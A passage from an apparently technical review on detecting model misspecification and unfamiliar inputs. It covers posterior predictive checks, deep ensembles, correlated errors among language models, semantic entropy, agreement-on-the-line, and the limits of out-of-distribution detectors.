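Leaving the catch-all's numbers open means using a set of probability distributions instead of one. Ratios between named hypotheses stay exact, but absolute probabilities become indefinite. For the coin, the catch-all could include the hypothesis that the observed sequence of 300 throws was inevitable, which gives the sequence a probability of 1, compared with about 10⁻⁹³ under the 60% hypothesis. If 1% is reserved for the catch-all and its likelihood can be anything from 0 to 1, its posterior can be anything from 0 to almost 100%.

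A narrower set would give a more useful range, but choosing one means making an assumption about what is missing. Wenmackers and Romeijn accept that their framework gives guidance only assuming that the truth is among the named hypotheses. They also do not model the decision to look for a new hypothesis.

In economics, *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2013) addresses a similar problem in decision-making by modelling people who discover new actions, new consequences, or new links between the two. Its rule is that a discovery should not change the relative probabilities of events the person already knew about. Suppose someone gives heads 60% and tails 40%, and then learns that a coin can land on its edge. The rule keeps the ratio of heads to tails at 3 to 2 but does not determine how much probability the edge should get. It allows 59.4% heads, 39.6% tails and 1% edge, but also 30%, 20%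 and 50%.

Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) extend the model to discoveries that rule out something the person had thought possible. In both versions, the discovery comes from outside the model. The theory describes how to revise beliefs after a discovery but gives no sign beforehand that one is coming.

### Testing a model without a rival

Gelman and Shalizi recommend testing a model directly against data, without a catch-all or a rival theory. In a posterior predictive check, the statistician draws parameter values from the posterior, uses them to simulate data sets of the same size as the real one, and compares a chosen feature of the simulated and real data. After 300 throws of the coin, nearly all the simulations use the 60% hypothesis, so they average 180 heads, and only about 3 in 10,000 have as few as 150. The check therefore exposes a problem when the posterior is almost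 certain of the 60% hypothesis.

For example, Gelman and a colleague studied how redrawing electoral districts affects partisan bias in US state legislatures. Their first model assumed that redistricting shifts the bias by a constant amount, whatever the bias was before. A graph showed that this model fitted badly, because past bias predicted later bias much more strongly in states that had kept their districts. With a revised model, they concluded instead that redistricting mainly reduced bias, whichever party the bias had favored. No one had specified this model until the graph showed that the first one was wrong.

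A check detects only failures that affect the feature it tests. If a coin alternates between heads and tails, but a model assumes independent throws with a 50% chance of heads, the number of heads will fit the model, and only a check on the order of the throws will reveal the pattern. Gelman and Shalizi also mention a dispute over whether posterior predictive checks are powerful enough to be useful. One concern is that the same data often serve for both fitting and testing, which makes a bad model look better than it is.

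A failed check is not always serious. Gelman and Shalizi expect every model in social science to fail given enough data, so the statistician has to judge whether a particular failure affects the conclusions. The response is often to build a larger model that contains the old one as a special case. Allowing any bias between 0 and 1 would solve the problem with the fair coin, but not the problem with the alternating coin.

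### When the surprise comes too late

A predictor in continuous use could run such checks as data arrive and raise an alarm after a run of surprising outcomes, but a single run is weak evidence. If the 60% hypothesis is true, five tails in a row have only a 1% chance at any given point. Even so, 300 throws will contain about two such runs on average, compared with between four and five for a fair coin.

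Any exact sequence of 300 throws is extremely improbable under every hypothesis, including the true one, so low probability alone does not indicate a problem. The monitor has to compare the observed surprise with the amount expected under the model. If surprise is measured as −log₂ of the probability given to each outcome, the expected average under the 60% hypothesis is 0.97 bits per throw, while a fair coin produces an average of 1.03. But for a model that always predicts 50/50, the expected and observed surprise are both exactly 1 bit per throw whatever happens, even with a two-headed coin. Detecting that error requires a different check, such as counting heads.

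Reliable detection also takes time. If the coin is fair, it takes about 210 throws to have a 90% chance of rejecting the 60% hypothesis at the usual 5% level, based on the count of heads. By then the posterior odds typically favor 60% over 30% by about a million to one. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but lengthen the delay.

People may therefore act on a model's prediction before they see the evidence against the model. After two positive tests, the food inspector's posterior for a careless kitchen is 99.75%. A careless kitchen has a 4% chance of producing two positives, which is unusual but not alarming. If she closes restaurants at 99%, she will close this one before the results are surprising enough to make her suspect the strips. She can reopen it later, so this error is at least partly reversible.

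A model can influence which data its user collects, so the user may never see the data that would contradict it. Esponda and Pouzo (2026) review the theory of such cases in *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*. Suppose a shop owner believes that sales fall in a straight line as the price rises, but they actually drop sharply above $10. If the straight line implies that the best price is about $6, the owner will keep charging about that much, see sales that fit the line, and never try the prices above $10 that would disprove it.

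Monitoring offers no protection if the first surprise is a disaster. Suppose that engineers assume a cable stretches in proportion to its load, and that every load up to 20 tonnes has fitted this rule. The posterior for stretch per tonne is narrow, and every check has passed. If the cable snaps under 40 tonnes, the break is the first observation that counts against the model. Testing a spare cable would have revealed the danger safely, but the engineers had no reason from the existing readings to run that test. Where no safe test exists, any caution has to be in place before the first surprise, which is the idea behind agents designed to be pessimistic about unknowns.

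## What agreement between models shows

A model's own probabilities cannot reveal a possibility that the model leaves out. A second model may leave out different ones. When the two give different answers, at least one is wrong. Agreement is harder to interpret, because the models may both be right or may share a mistake.

### Deep ensembles

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell set out the standard recipe for neural networks in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016). A developer trains several networks, typically five, with the same design and data but different random starting weights and example orders, then averages their predicted probabilities. The training data push the networks towards similar answers on familiar inputs but constrain them less elsewhere, so the developer treats disagreement as a sign that an input is outside the networks'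 competence. The usual measure of disagreement is the mutual information from the entropy formula.

The method became popular because it needs almost no change to ordinary training, the networks can train in parallel, and averaging their predictions also improves accuracy. On ImageNet, using five networks instead of one reduced the error rate from 22.2% to 19.1%. Ensembles also ranked first on most measures in the 2019 benchmark by Ovadia and colleagues.

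Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits and then tested them on letters. The ensemble's uncertainty about the letters rose as they added networks, while Monte Carlo dropout still gave near-certain predictions for some of them. But the networks in the ensemble agreed most on the letter "I". It looks like the digit 1, so they all made the same mistake despite starting from different random weights.

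### Independent errors and shared errors

Suppose five models answer yes-or-no questions and each is wrong 20% of the time. The chance that all five are wrong is 0.2⁵, or 0.03%, if their errors are independent, and 20% if their errors always coincide.

In the intermediate case, shown in the middle column of the table, all five models share a blind spot and are wrong on the same 10% of the questions. They err independently on the rest, and each model's overall error rate is still 20%.

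| | Independent errors | Shared blind spot | Errors always coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five are wrong | 0.03% | 10% | 20% |
| All five agree | 33% | 60% | 100% |
| A unanimous answer is wrong | 0.1% | 17% | 20% |
| The majority is wrong | 5.8% | 11% | 20% |

A unanimous answer is almost as unreliable as a single model's answer, even though only half of each model's errors come from the blind spot. The individual error rates are the same in all three columns, so we cannot infer from them how reliable a unanimous answer is.

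Members of a deep ensemble can easily share a blind spot because they have the same data, design and training method. If all the wolves in the training pictures stand in snow, every member may learn to associate snow with wolves and then call a husky in snow a wolf.

### Replacing the ensemble with one larger network

On shifted images, the members of an ensemble tend to be more uncertain on average and to disagree more. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, tested whether the disagreement adds anything to the members' own uncertainty. They compared familiar and shifted images on which the members were equally uncertain on average, using ten ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet. Disagreement was almost the same for both kinds of image, so it added little information about the shift beyond a single network's uncertainty.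 They also showed that exact Bayesian inference produces more disagreement on shifted data even when average uncertainty is equal, so a deep ensemble is a biased substitute for a true posterior.

They next compared an ensemble of four networks with one wider network that matched it on both familiar and newly collected photographs. Both improved on a single small network for largely the same images, and the correlation between their gains was 0.81 on familiar photographs and 0.76 on the new ones. More generally, an ensemble was about as accurate and well calibrated on images from a different distribution as one would expect a single network to be if it were equally good on familiar images.

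This can be true even though Ovadia and colleagues found that doubling a network's filters did not improve its calibration under shift. Widening a network does not guarantee that it will match an ensemble on familiar images. Abe and colleagues acknowledge that training a single network to match an ensemble can be difficult. They still regard ensembles as a reliable way to improve performance, but they object to treating disagreement as separate evidence about unfamiliar inputs.

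### Why disagreement shrinks in large models

*Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2023) found that training an ensemble's members to differ more helps small networks but harms large ones when it makes the individual members less accurate. Large networks are confidently right about most inputs, and training them to disagree spoils many of those predictions. In more than 1,000 ensembles that the researchers built from 304 existing networks, mixing different designs brought a slight gain. Using more powerful members brought a much larger one, even though those members disagreed less. A developer who picks the most accurate ensemble may therefore end up with a weaker warning signal.

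Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, offers a possible explanation for the loss of disagreement. If the probability of "cat" for one picture varies between networks with a standard deviation of 0.3, the averages of separate groups of 12 networks vary with a standard deviation of only 0.3 ÷ √12, or about 0.09. When each group counts as one model, most of the disagreement between models disappears, although the networks inside them disagree as much as before. When Kirsch divided 24 CIFAR-10 networks into ever larger groups, disagreement between the groups about photographs of house numbers collapsed, and its AUROC for telling those photographs from familiar ones slowly declined.

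Kirsch suggests that a wide network may already average over many different parts of itself, and so act like an ensemble. In ensembles of small networks trained on MNIST digits, disagreement fell on both familiar and unfamiliar images as the networks got wider, while accuracy hardly changed. Kirsch then extracted ten different sub-networks from a single wide network, and these recovered much of the lost disagreement. This result is consistent with the explanation but does not prove it.

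A detector can improve even when its models disagree less. In the MNIST experiment, the AUROC for detecting pictures of clothing rose slightly as the networks got wider. But a detector could miss unfamiliar inputs if a developer switches from narrow networks to wider ones and keeps the same alarm threshold.

### Correlated errors across language models

Language models from different companies can still make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Some wrong options are probably more tempting than others, which would raise the figure for any group of test-takers. But the more accurate two models were,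 the more often their wrong answers matched, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable.

Researchers summarize the effect of shared errors as an effective number of independent models:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ),

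where n is the actual number of models and ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two models. In the blind-spot example ρ is 0.44, so the five models count as 1.8. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise the effective number above 1/ρ, which is 2.25.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families. The models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine models counted as 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%. The correct answer was defined as the majority view of 100 people, who often disagreed, so some of the "errors"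 may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But even on the items where at least 80% of the people agreed, the nine models counted as only 2.7.

Newer models share even more of their errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had language models choose the better of two replies to a prompt. The table gives results for the same 400 pairs.

| Models | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number | Accuracy of majority vote |
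|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six frontier models and the five small ones | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three strong models made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. They were still much more accurate than the small models, and their vote was more accurate than that of the larger mixed group. Models with highly correlated errors can therefore be reliable, but their agreement adds little to the answer of any one of them.

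The effective number can mislead. Hossain and colleagues changed the reference answers so that some of the models failed together on certain pairs. The correlation between votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, so the group looked more independent even though its majority decisions had become less reliable. Detecting such failures requires some examples with trusted answers.

Studies of other tasks also find shared errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best model alone. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer, but the vote did not always select it. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by three older models on 568 questions and found error correlations of 0.74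 to 0.82. It gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range for human forecasters.

### Asking one model the same question repeatedly

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. Asking it several times can substitute for an ensemble and takes less computation. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, define the consistency of an answer as the probability that another independently generated response gives an equivalent one. They stress that consistency is not the probability that the answer is right, although the two tend to rise together. Some developers train models to predict their own consistency, as a later section describes.

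Counting matching answers is harder when the model replies in full sentences, because "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" differ in wording but not in meaning. Semantic entropy deals with this. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes the calculation:

1. Generate several answers to the same question.
2. Group the answers that have the same meaning. A common test is whether each answer implies the other, which a second language model can judge.
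3. Calculate the entropy of the probabilities of the groups.

Suppose someone asks a model ten times for the birth year of a minor poet. The model answers 1871 four times, 1868 three times, 1880 twice and 1859 once. The semantic entropy is 1.85 bits, which suggests that the model is guessing. If it answers 1871 all ten times, the semantic entropy is zero, whether or not that year is correct.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) designed the method in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* to catch confabulations, which are wrong answers that are also arbitrary. They say these are only some of the false statements that language models make. A model that has learned a common misconception will tend to repeat it, so semantic entropy will be low.

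*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) classed an error as self-consistent if 16 answers to a question all had the same wrong meaning. Across four models and two sets of questions, semantic entropy separated right answers from inconsistent errors with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92. For self-consistent errors, the AUROC was 0.36 to 0.54, no better than guessing. This failure follows almost directly from the definition of self-consistent errors, but semantic entropy also does poorly on errors not selected for consistency. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), its AUROC was 0.58 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions.

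Tan and colleagues also counted both kinds of error in models with 1 to 72 billion weights. Inconsistent errors were much rarer in larger models, while the number of self-consistent errors was about the same or slightly higher. Repeated sampling cannot detect self-consistent errors, so it misses a larger share of the errors that larger models make.

A second model can help detect self-consistent errors. Llama3.1-70B consistently repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. This is far below the overlap in the multiple-choice studies, perhaps because open questions allow many more wrong answers. The criterion is also stricter, since the second model has to give the same wrong answer every time.

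*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) compares repeated samples from one model with answers from different models. Errors correlated at 0.68 between samples from one model, 0.52 between models of the same family and 0.47 between models of different families. On problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, the consensus of two to four different models was 12 to 17 percentage points more accurate than the consensus of the same number of samples from one model. But the degree of agreement between different models was a worse predictor of which answers were right, with an AUROC 0.10 to 0.13 lower than for agreement between samples from one model.

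### Predicting accuracy from agreement

The best result for agreement between models concerns whole data sets. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) used agreement to predict how accurate image classifiers would be on unlabeled, shifted data.

Earlier researchers had noticed that if they plot many networks by their accuracy on familiar data and on shifted data, the points often fall close to a straight line. Finding that line requires labels for the shifted data. Baek and colleagues plotted agreement instead, which is the share of inputs on which two networks give the same answer. Whenever the accuracies fell on a line, the agreements did too, and the two lines had nearly the same slope and height. The method has four steps:

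1. Measure the agreement between many pairs of networks, on familiar data and on unlabelled shifted data.
2. Put the results on a probit scale, which converts each percentage into the matching point on a bell curve and makes the pattern straighter.
3. Fit a line to the agreements.
4. Use this line to convert each network's accuracy on familiar data into a prediction for the shifted data.

For CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected set of CIFAR-10-style photographs, the agreement line has a slope of 0.857 and an intercept of −0.205. An accuracy of 95% on familiar images is 1.645 on the probit scale, which the line converts to 1.205, or a predicted accuracy of 88.6% on CIFAR-10.1. The accuracy line, which requires labels, gives 87.9%.

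The table shows how well a line fits the points for five of the shifts. An R² of 1 means that the points lie exactly on the line.

| Shifted data | R² for accuracy | R² for agreement |
|---|---|---|
| New photographs (CIFAR-10.1) | 0.999 | 0.997 |
| Artificial fog | 0.995 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images | 0.998 | 0.995 |
| Wildlife cameras | 0.74 | 0.42 |
| Cancer tissue | 0.26 | 0.23 |

Where the pattern held, the predictions were off by 2 percentage points or less on average. The pattern failed for the wildlife camera and tissue images, but users could detect this without labels from the scatter in the agreements. Even on such data sets, the method predicted accuracy better than competing methods.

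The method can work despite shared errors because it uses only the change in agreement between familiar and shifted data, and doesn't assume that two networks are right when they agree. Baek and colleagues call the match between the lines unintuitive, and in their tests it appeared only for neural networks, not for other methods such as random forests. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024), which adapts the method to large pretrained models, notes that the accuracy pattern also fails on SearchQA, a question-answering data set. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) concludes that neither pattern holds under every kind of shift.

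The result is an average over a collection of inputs, so it cannot show which answers are wrong. The check for scatter also fails when the labels for cats and dogs swap, as in the earlier example. Every network gives the same answers as before, so agreement is unchanged and the points lie on a perfect line. For a network that used to be right 95% of the time, the method would still predict 95% accuracy, but the actual accuracy would be 5%.

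## Detectors for unfamiliar inputs

The signals described so far are meant to estimate how far to trust an answer. A novelty detector is meant to judge whether the input comes from the same process as the training data. Guérin and colleagues showed that even a perfect detector would miss a classifier's errors on familiar inputs. But when an input belongs to a class the classifier has never seen, every answer it can give is wrong, so a detector that reliably flagged such inputs would still prevent many errors.

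### The task and four ways to score an input

*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) formalizes the task. The developer has labeled examples only of the familiar classes. In use, an unknown share of inputs comes from other classes. The system has to label the familiar inputs correctly and flag the rest.

A detector gives each input a score, with higher values for inputs that look familiar, and flags everything below a threshold. A common threshold accepts 95% of familiar inputs. The miss rate is the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector accepts at that threshold.

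The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability, which is the classifier's ordinary confidence. Some variants use the class scores before softmax, f_1, …, f_K, by taking the largest score or the "energy", log(e^(f_1) + … + e^(f_K)). Softmax gives the same probabilities for class scores of 20 and 15 as for scores of 1 and −4, but the first pair has an energy of 20.0 and the second has an energy of 1.0.

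A second family measures distance between features. The Mahalanobis score is

s(x) = −min over classes c of (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c).

Here e(x) is the list of features the network computes just before its last layer, μ_c is the average of those features over the training examples of class c, and Σ is a covariance matrix that describes how the features vary around the class averages. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ measures each deviation relative to its usual spread. If the features are independent, a feature that deviates by 5 adds 1 to the squared distance when its standard deviation is 5, and 25 when its standard deviation is 1.

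A third score comes from generative models, which learn a probability density p(x) over the inputs. The detector flags inputs with a low density, also called a low likelihood.

The fourth approach, outlier exposure, changes the training. The developer collects sample outliers and trains the classifier to spread its confidence evenly over the K classes when it receives one:

loss = cross-entropy on familiar examples + α × cross-entropy between an even split and the predictions on outliers.

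The number α sets the weight of the outliers. Hein and colleagues used the same idea when they trained networks on noise images.

### Features that overlap and features that distract

Li and colleagues argue that the usual scores measure something other than the probability that an input came from a different distribution. Softmax confidence reflects doubt about which familiar label fits, so a cat-and-dog classifier can be confident that an airplane is a dog. The Mahalanobis score reflects how unusual the features are.

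In their simplest experiment, a network trained on photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks reached 95% accuracy. The researchers then showed it dogs, whose features overlapped almost completely with those of cats. The Mahalanobis score detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

For larger networks trained on ImageNet, Li and colleagues measured how much of the detectors' failure comes from information missing from the networks' features. They trained a linear classifier, the "oracle", on the features of familiar and unfamiliar images, labeled as such. Even with these labels, which no real detector has, the oracle could not cleanly separate ImageNet's usual 1,000 classes from ImageNet-OOD, a collection of photographs from other classes. Li and colleagues treat the oracle's remaining error as the minimum for every method that uses the same features. The true minimum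 may be somewhat lower, because a linear classifier can't follow a curved boundary.

Much of the remaining gap came from features irrelevant to the type of novelty being detected. When the researchers kept only some of the main directions of variation, choosing how many by looking at the unfamiliar images, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. For vision transformers, this closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle. But the best directions for detecting ImageNet-OOD worsened detection of texture photographs and of iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs, so a developer would need to know what kind of novelty to expect before choosing the features.

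Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, discusses this critique and reports a similar gap in 19 settings. Classifiers trained on labeled examples of familiar and unfamiliar inputs separated the two with an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector fitted only to familiar inputs matched them. The gap was modest for four types of scanned document left out of training, where the plain Mahalanobis score reached 0.86 to 0.94, compared with 0.96 to 0.99 for the classifiers trained with labels.

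Balachandran also found that a faulty benchmark can be badly misleading. One test counted memos as unfamiliar even though the network had trained on them and the detector's reference data included them. The detector scored 0.326, worse than guessing, because it correctly treated memos as familiar. Removing memos from the training data raised the score to 0.911. A check for this fault flagged only one of 24 standard pairs of image data sets, and that pair is hard to separate even without the fault.

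### Doubt about the label

A classifier's low confidence can be appropriate even when the input is familiar. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects and could correctly receive more than one label. Li and colleagues found that confidence was lower on these photographs than on other familiar ones, and that confidence separated these photographs from ImageNet-OOD images with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

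The opposite failure is giving an unfamiliar input a confident label. Pictures of striped surfaces belong to none of the ImageNet classes, but confidence on them was indistinguishable from that on familiar images. Across 14 networks and three collections of unfamiliar images, softmax confidence missed an average of 66.5% of the unfamiliar images. Detectors based on the largest class score, the energy, or the entropy of the prediction each missed over 60%.

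The pattern also appears in text. BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, was 96% accurate on familiar material. Confidence-based detectors failed to flag at least 95% of sentence pairs based on image captions. These pairs involve the same task in a different style, so the model may have judged many of them correctly.

Combining scores helps only sometimes. The sum of the softmax and Mahalanobis scores detected textures better for some networks but gave no clear advantage on the other two collections. If a network gives a dog the same features as a cat, both scores will be wrong.

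### Epistemic uncertainty and sample outliers

Li and colleagues object to epistemic uncertainty, which researchers often propose as a more principled score, because it shrinks as familiar data accumulate. They trained a Bayesian last layer, using the Laplace approximation, to distinguish airplanes, dogs and trucks. As they added training images, the posterior narrowed and the layer got worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs, until it did about as badly as an ordinary one. With unlimited familiar data, epistemic uncertainty would disappear, although unfamiliar inputs would still exist.

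This argument assumes that familiar data eventually determine all the weights, which they never do in the dead-pixel example. But the remaining uncertainty comes from the prior and is still about the label.

Outlier exposure trains a network to have low confidence on many unusual images. This adds information that the familiar data lack, but it can also make the network worse at recognizing familiar things in unusual conditions. Li and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with outliers from a large collection of small photographs. Detection improved for most kinds of new image, but not for handwritten digits, which look very different from the training outliers. Accuracy on shifted versions of the familiar classes, such as blurred or newly collected photographs, fell by more than 10 points.

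A related method adds a class for "anything else". The researchers trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class but failed to put hamsters and mice there, which are more like porcupines than like cups.

### Why a likelihood score can be backwards

A generative model seems better suited to the task because it describes the familiar inputs instead of the differences between their classes. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) tested this with Glow, a model that computes exact densities. The paper reports results in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher likelihood.

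| Training data | Familiar test images | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 3.464 | 2.389 (house numbers) |
| Pictures of clothing | 2.958 | 1.833 (handwritten digits) |

In both cases the model gave the unfamiliar digits a higher likelihood than the kind of image it had learned from. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so the difference in the first row amounts to about 3,300 bits per image. Two other types of generative model showed the same effect. However, a model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 photographs a higher likelihood than house numbers.

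For a simplified version of Glow, Nalisnick and colleagues trace the difference partly to the means and variances of the two data sets. For example, suppose an input consists of 100 independent Gaussian numbers, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A typical input lies about 10 units from the center, because √100 = 10, but the density is e^50 times higher at the center than at that distance. A data set with a similar mean and lower variance can therefore receive higher densities than the training data.

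The natural fix is a typicality test, which flags inputs whose density is unusually high or unusually low, and so would flag the center of the Gaussian. But Li and colleagues point out that the result depends on which property the test examines. The point at the center is atypical in its distance from the center, which is zero instead of 10, but typical in the average of its 100 numbers, which is also zero.

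Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, raise a problem that better models cannot solve. A density is probability per unit of some measurement, so it changes with the measurement. If an invertible function f re-describes the input x, then

density of f(x) = density of x ÷ |f′(x)|.

Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides between 0 and 1 meter, and the probability density of side length x is 2x. The table gives the probability densities of a small and a large cube under three equivalent descriptions.

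| Description | Cube with side 0.1 m | Cube with side 0.9 m |
|---|---|---|
| Side length | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| Area of a face | 1 | 1 |
| Volume | 6.7 | 0.74 |

A density-based detector can flag a small cube as anomalous when cubes are described by side length, and a large one when the same cubes are described by volume. If they are described by area, every cube has the same density. Le Lan and Dinh show that almost any distribution has some description that makes its density uniform, and that typicality tests also fail under that description. *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations* (2022) works through a similar failure, in which a change of variables moves the anomalies to where ordinary events are common. Every detector uses a particular description of its inputs, such as pixel values or network features. The choice of description is therefore an assumption about what counts as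 unusual, and Le Lan and Dinh ask researchers to make it explicit.

The ratio p(x | unfamiliar) ÷ p(x) would settle the matter, since the effect of the description cancels out, but computing it requires a model of the unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues illustrate this with familiar inputs drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0 and unfamiliar ones from a Gaussian with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. Using the true density of the familiar inputs as the detector gives an AUROC of 0.855. A detector that treats lower numbers as more familiar gets 0.921, even though the corresponding density model, with a mean far below zero, fits the familiar data very poorly. If the unfamiliar inputs had a mean of −2 instead, that detector's AUROC would be 0.079.

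The same conflict appeared in real features. The Mahalanobis score amounts to a Gaussian density model for each class, and as the researchers deliberately worsened its fit to ImageNet features, detection of ImageNet-OOD steadily improved. Newer generative models can fail too. A diffusion model trained on ImageNet detected textures very poorly, though it did reasonably well on iNaturalist. It could often reconstruct noisy pictures of textures accurately despite never having trained on them.

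### What familiar data alone can guarantee

Whether detection is learnable depends on which familiar and unfamiliar distributions are assumed to be possible. Fang and colleagues call detection learnable if there is a single algorithm whose error approaches the best achievable as familiar data accumulate, whichever of those distributions it faces.

Detection of unfamiliar inputs is provably not learnable without restrictions on the distributions. The main obstacle is overlap, where some images could come from either the familiar or the unfamiliar distribution. The best rule accepts those images if unfamiliar inputs are rare in use and rejects them if unfamiliar inputs are common, but the training data contain no information about which case applies.

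Fang and colleagues prove a second impossibility result that holds even without overlap. It applies to detectors of limited complexity, under mild conditions on which inputs they can accept or flag. For standard fully connected networks without overlap, detection is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet that condition, but the number of possible CIFAR-10-sized images has about 7,400 digits, so meeting it helps little in practice. An extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), proves similar impossibility results for AUROC, so the results do not depend on a badly chosen threshold. Both papers conclude that no detector will work in every situation.

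Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, are more optimistic. They distinguish two guarantees. Under the weaker one, the detector eventually becomes accurate, but nobody can say beforehand how many examples it will need. The stronger one specifies a fixed number of examples that is always enough.

| Assumption | Weaker guarantee | Stronger guarantee |
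|---|---|---|
| Familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap | No | No |
| They are at least a known distance apart | Yes | Only if the familiar region has a known maximum size |
| They never overlap, and one of the two densities changes smoothly, within known limits | Yes | Only if the familiar region has a known maximum size |
| They never overlap, and the familiar region is convex | Not in two or more dimensions | Not in two or more dimensions |
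| The same, and the familiar inputs have a density | Yes | Not in two or more dimensions |

The first row also disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that a sufficiently simple class of detectors would make the problem learnable. Suppose the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the only unfamiliar input is one number that never appears in the training data. After a thousand examples, infinitely many other numbers haven't appeared either. A useful detector has to accept nearly all of these unseen numbers, but it can't tell which one to reject. In general, if half the inputs in use are unfamiliar, every algorithm has an expected error of at least 25% in some case where familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap.

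If the minimum distance between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is known, a detector can accept any input closer than that to a training example. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it wrongly rejects fewer familiar ones as training examples are added. If the familiar inputs come from a convex region and have a probability density, the detector can instead accept any input in the convex hull of the training examples.

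Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may succeed in practice because real data often have such favorable properties. But the distance condition has to hold in whatever space the detector uses. In the network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks, the features of cats and dogs overlapped, even though the animals are clearly different. The developer also has to know the minimum distance beforehand, which requires an assumption about unfamiliar inputs that have not yet appeared.

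### A test on medical records

Most of these experiments use images, and the unfamiliar inputs often come from an entirely different collection. In *Trust Issues*, Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) used unfamiliar inputs that a hospital might encounter. They trained models on two large American intensive-care data sets to predict, from a patient's first 48 hours, whether the patient would die in hospital. In each test, they left one group, such as emergency admissions or patients with epilepsy, out of training and checked whether uncertainty was higher for that group. The methods included single networks, ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout and two simple density models.

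The methods clearly detected only newborns. None was reliable for the other groups, including those defined by diagnosis, sex or ethnicity. The density models failed less badly than the classifiers and were also the best at recognizing patients from the other data set.

Failing to detect a new group of patients does harm only if predictions for that group are less accurate, as they were for emergency admissions. The AUROC for predicting death was 0.71 to 0.74 for these patients, compared with about 0.85 for patients in general, and detection was barely better than guessing. A hospital that had trained its model without emergency patients would have received worse predictions for them with no useful warning.

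Ulmer and colleagues also multiplied one randomly chosen measurement by factors from 10 to 10,000, as a faulty device or a typing error might. Most of the classifiers became more confident as the values became more extreme, so their detection scores fell well below 0.5. The ReLU theorem predicts this behavior far from the data. The density models did not have this problem, so even a simple one can help detect corrupted records. The networks were small, and the study doesn't show how large pretrained models would perform.

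### Where detectors help

The best argument for detectors is that broad pretraining improves them. A network that has learned from many kinds of images is more likely to have the features a new class requires. The table gives miss rates from the tests by Li and colleagues. The last network, DINOv2, learned from a huge collection of internet images.

| Network | ImageNet-OOD, softmax confidence | ImageNet-OOD, largest class score | Textures, softmax confidence | Textures, largest class score |
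|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83% | 85% | 71% | 57% |
| ResNet-50 | 77% | 80% | 66% | 54% |
| DINOv2, largest version | 56% | 45% | 48% | 34% |

These are large gains, but the biggest network still missed between a third and more than half of the outliers. The oracle's error on that network's features was still above 5% for ImageNet-OOD, and it was falling only slowly as networks grew. The best practical detector did much worse than the oracle.

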